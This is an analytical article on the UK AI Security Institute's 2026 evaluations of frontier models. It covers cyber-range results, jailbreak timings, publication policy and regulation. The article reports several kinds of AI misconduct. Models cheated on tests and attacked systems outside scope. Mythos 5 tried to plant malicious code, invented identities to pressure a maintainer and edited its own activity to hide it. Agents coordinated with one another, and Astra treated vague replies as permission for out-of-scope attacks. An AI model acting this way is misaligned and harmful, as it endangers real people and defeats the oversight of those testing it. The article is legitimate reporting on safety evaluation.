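GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The novice in AISI's example safety case has just under $30,000, enough for more than 170 runs at the median price, so money is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of attack. The main obstacles are the model's safeguards, which were switched off for this test, and the people defending the network, who were not part of it.

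The result is not a reliable forecast of attacks on real companies, partly because the simulation had no defenders. A real company might have staff watching for intruders, and they could well notice a model running experiments on their network for 15 hours. Zero Energy also has no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. However, a bigger budget or a human helper could have made the models more successful.

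A more important problem was a mistake in the network's configuration, which let the models reach internal systems directly when AISI had meant them to break in from outside first. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) still presents the result as a rapid advance since April, which seems right because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. But the runs measured what a model can do once it is inside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

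### Cheating and budgets

A published capability score can be too high or too low, for reasons that have nothing to do with safeguards. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it checked had cheated on its cyber tests, by searching the internet for answers, for instance, or attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model did this:

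| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the model that screened the records may have missed some cases. Cheating could noticeably raise scores. If a model succeeds in half its runs, and 14% of all runs are successes it got by cheating, discarding those runs lowers its success rate from 50% to about 42%. In practice the drop would be smaller, because many attempts to cheat fail. Asking the models doesn't help much, because they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half the cases.

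Small budgets, by contrast, can make tests understate risk, because agents do better when they can work for longer and most tests cap how much computing they may use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice to read every estimate of cyber risk together with the budget used to produce it. A developer may decide from a low score that a model doesn't need safeguards, even though a criminal who spends ten times as much as the tester might be able to misuse it.

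### The thinner record on safeguards

The December 2025 Trends Report is the institute's fullest public statement on safeguards. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they attacked. It also reports that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart.

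That is at least a 42-fold increase, but it is weak evidence of a trend because it compares only two systems. Testers broke the first with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes mostly reflect the time it took to look the attack up. If the developer had blocked known attacks and changed nothing else, the starting figure might have been an hour or more and the increase much smaller. The comparison does show that a developer can block the easiest attacks within six months.

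AISI has since published little about particular products. Its list of posts up to October 2026 includes several on how to test safeguards and one on an automated attack, but none devoted to how well a named commercial product's safeguards worked. Details such as six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's documents, and Anthropic described AISI's unfinished attack on Fable 5 in the model's system card.

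Under this arrangement, the developer decides which results appear and in how much detail. The companies deserve credit for publishing some unflattering results, but outsiders can't compare the figures from one model to the next. By contrast, AISI ran the same test, The Last Ones, on each model and published the results under its own name, so anyone can see that models improved.

AISI's secrecy is partly justified. *Our Research Agenda* says the work is too sensitive for AISI to publish all its methods, and it omits all details of the chemistry and biology research. The institute also draws on national security expertise that private testers lack, which makes its tests more realistic but its reports harder to publish.

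### The case for and against publication

A public result lets outsiders check what a developer claims about its own model. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cyber partly because, in the company's own tests, the model had broken out of a browser's protections and taken full control of a well-defended operating system. Such an alarming claim also advertises the product. When AI companies disclosed that their agents had attacked outsiders during tests in summer 2026, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Zero Energy is evidence for OpenAI's rating and comes from a body that doesn't sell the model, although it appeared three months after the release.

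Publishing results also builds a baseline. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute tests systems both before and after release so that it can compare new ones with them. But tests become less useful as models improve. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to remain a challenge for much longer. Once every new model solves a range every time, the range can only measure speed and cost. If the range is redesigned, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

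The most obvious benefit of publishing test results is that it warns defenders, including thousands of network administrators whom a private briefing to ministers could not reach. On the day the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC told British organisations to revisit any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, fix flaws within hours and cut unnecessary connections to the internet.

But a report can also help attackers. They can learn from a capability result which model is most worth misusing, though they could probably guess that from the developer's advertising. A working jailbreak is far more dangerous to publish, at least until the developer has blocked it. Most of the information missing from the safeguard record falls between these two in risk. AISI could name the product and the date, and report how many hours its experts spent, what inside information they had, how it defined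 success, how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserved, and whether a retest confirmed the fix. Nobody could reproduce the jailbreak from these details. Knowing that a product was broken in six hours might encourage attackers, but AISI has already said that it has broken every system it tried.

The more serious risk of publishing is damage to the institute's relationship with developers. A company that dislikes a report can decline to hand over its next model, leaving the institute with nothing to publish and no chance to get weaknesses fixed before release. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". If private reports lead to better safeguards, some silence may be justified. But the public can't judge how worthwhile this trade-off is, because most of the evidence for the improvement is also private.

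According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that the British institute and its American counterpart use different methods. Critics of the institute similarly argue that unstandardised tests can't establish that a model is safe or unsafe, and that the institute's findings aren't binding. Both objections are reasonable, and both are reasons to publish more about how each test defines success, because outsiders can allow for differences in method only if they know what those differences are.

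### The July 2026 incident

In December 2025 the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, agents in one of the institute's tests attacked real people.

The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had also left the agents connected to the internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not sanctioned, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They were unevenly spread:

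| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Mythos 5 also sent harmful files to real people, one of whom was suspicious enough to open the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only somebody's vigilance prevented harm.

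In the table, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but the runs were not independent, so these rates may not be a reliable measure of how the models differ. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The only run in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its task was partly a result of this, since OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used an access token left by another company's agent. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

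The test environments were connected to the internet on purpose, so no agent escaped by going online. AISI gives several reasons for what the agents did there. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but did not explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. Nobody was watching the runs live. The institute's general security monitoring detected odd traffic on the third day after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of that.

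The institute had some warning from an earlier case, which it described in a July post on cheating published four days before the activity began. A model had used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems during a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The later incident also involved an open internet connection and a faulty task. AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

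Others made similar mistakes that summer. Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, told its agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. One agent broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* cited the AISI incident as evidence of lax safeguards around testing in general. The criticism is fair, because a capability evaluation removes the protections that stop a model from attacking people, and the tester has to replace them with others.

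### What the institute changed

AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) announced that most testing could resume. AISI had made three changes: agents get internet access only if someone can justify it, monitoring can flag or block an action during a run, and designers assume from the start that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. The institute also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It ran Zero Energy offline with separate monitoring.

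OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the pause. That may be one reason OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguard testing describes no round by AISI, although this is a guess.

Before the release, AISI tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July. To do this safely, it used language models to simulate the whole environment, so no website, developer or code project was real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval.

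Even when AISI stated that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack, so testers need the network controls as well as clear instructions. The simulation's main weakness is that Astra may have detected the simulation and might behave differently with real targets. The classifiers were also off in this test. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, but the study did not measure how often they do.

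### Governments with more power or less money

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI a copy, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had received the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that later that month the White House asked both companies to hold back new models from foreign testers until American officials had examined them.

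AISI regained access in October after lobbying by British ministers, and began testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, when asked whether the arrangement would last, said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must "be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Nothing suggests that the institute's publications caused the interruption, but its access evidently depends on the American government as well as on the companies.

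The American testing body, CAISI, has much less funding, about $10 million for 2026. The British figure of £360 million (about $480 million) probably covers several years, so the annual gap is narrower than the totals suggest. CAISI also relies on voluntary cooperation for its tests, but it is part of a government that can stop a release, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wants to sell in the EU therefore can't refuse to cooperate, although it can in Britain. But the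 Commission also needs testers who can break a well-defended system within hours, and few people can do that.

Britain is moving slightly towards legal compulsion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would provide for reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses. As described, they would not give AISI a right to test a model or delay its release. A legal right to early access would make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill, which would make it easier to publish safeguard results. It would help less if a foreign government told its companies not to share their models, because British law can penalise a company for selling an untested model in Britain but can't make the US government let the company share it.
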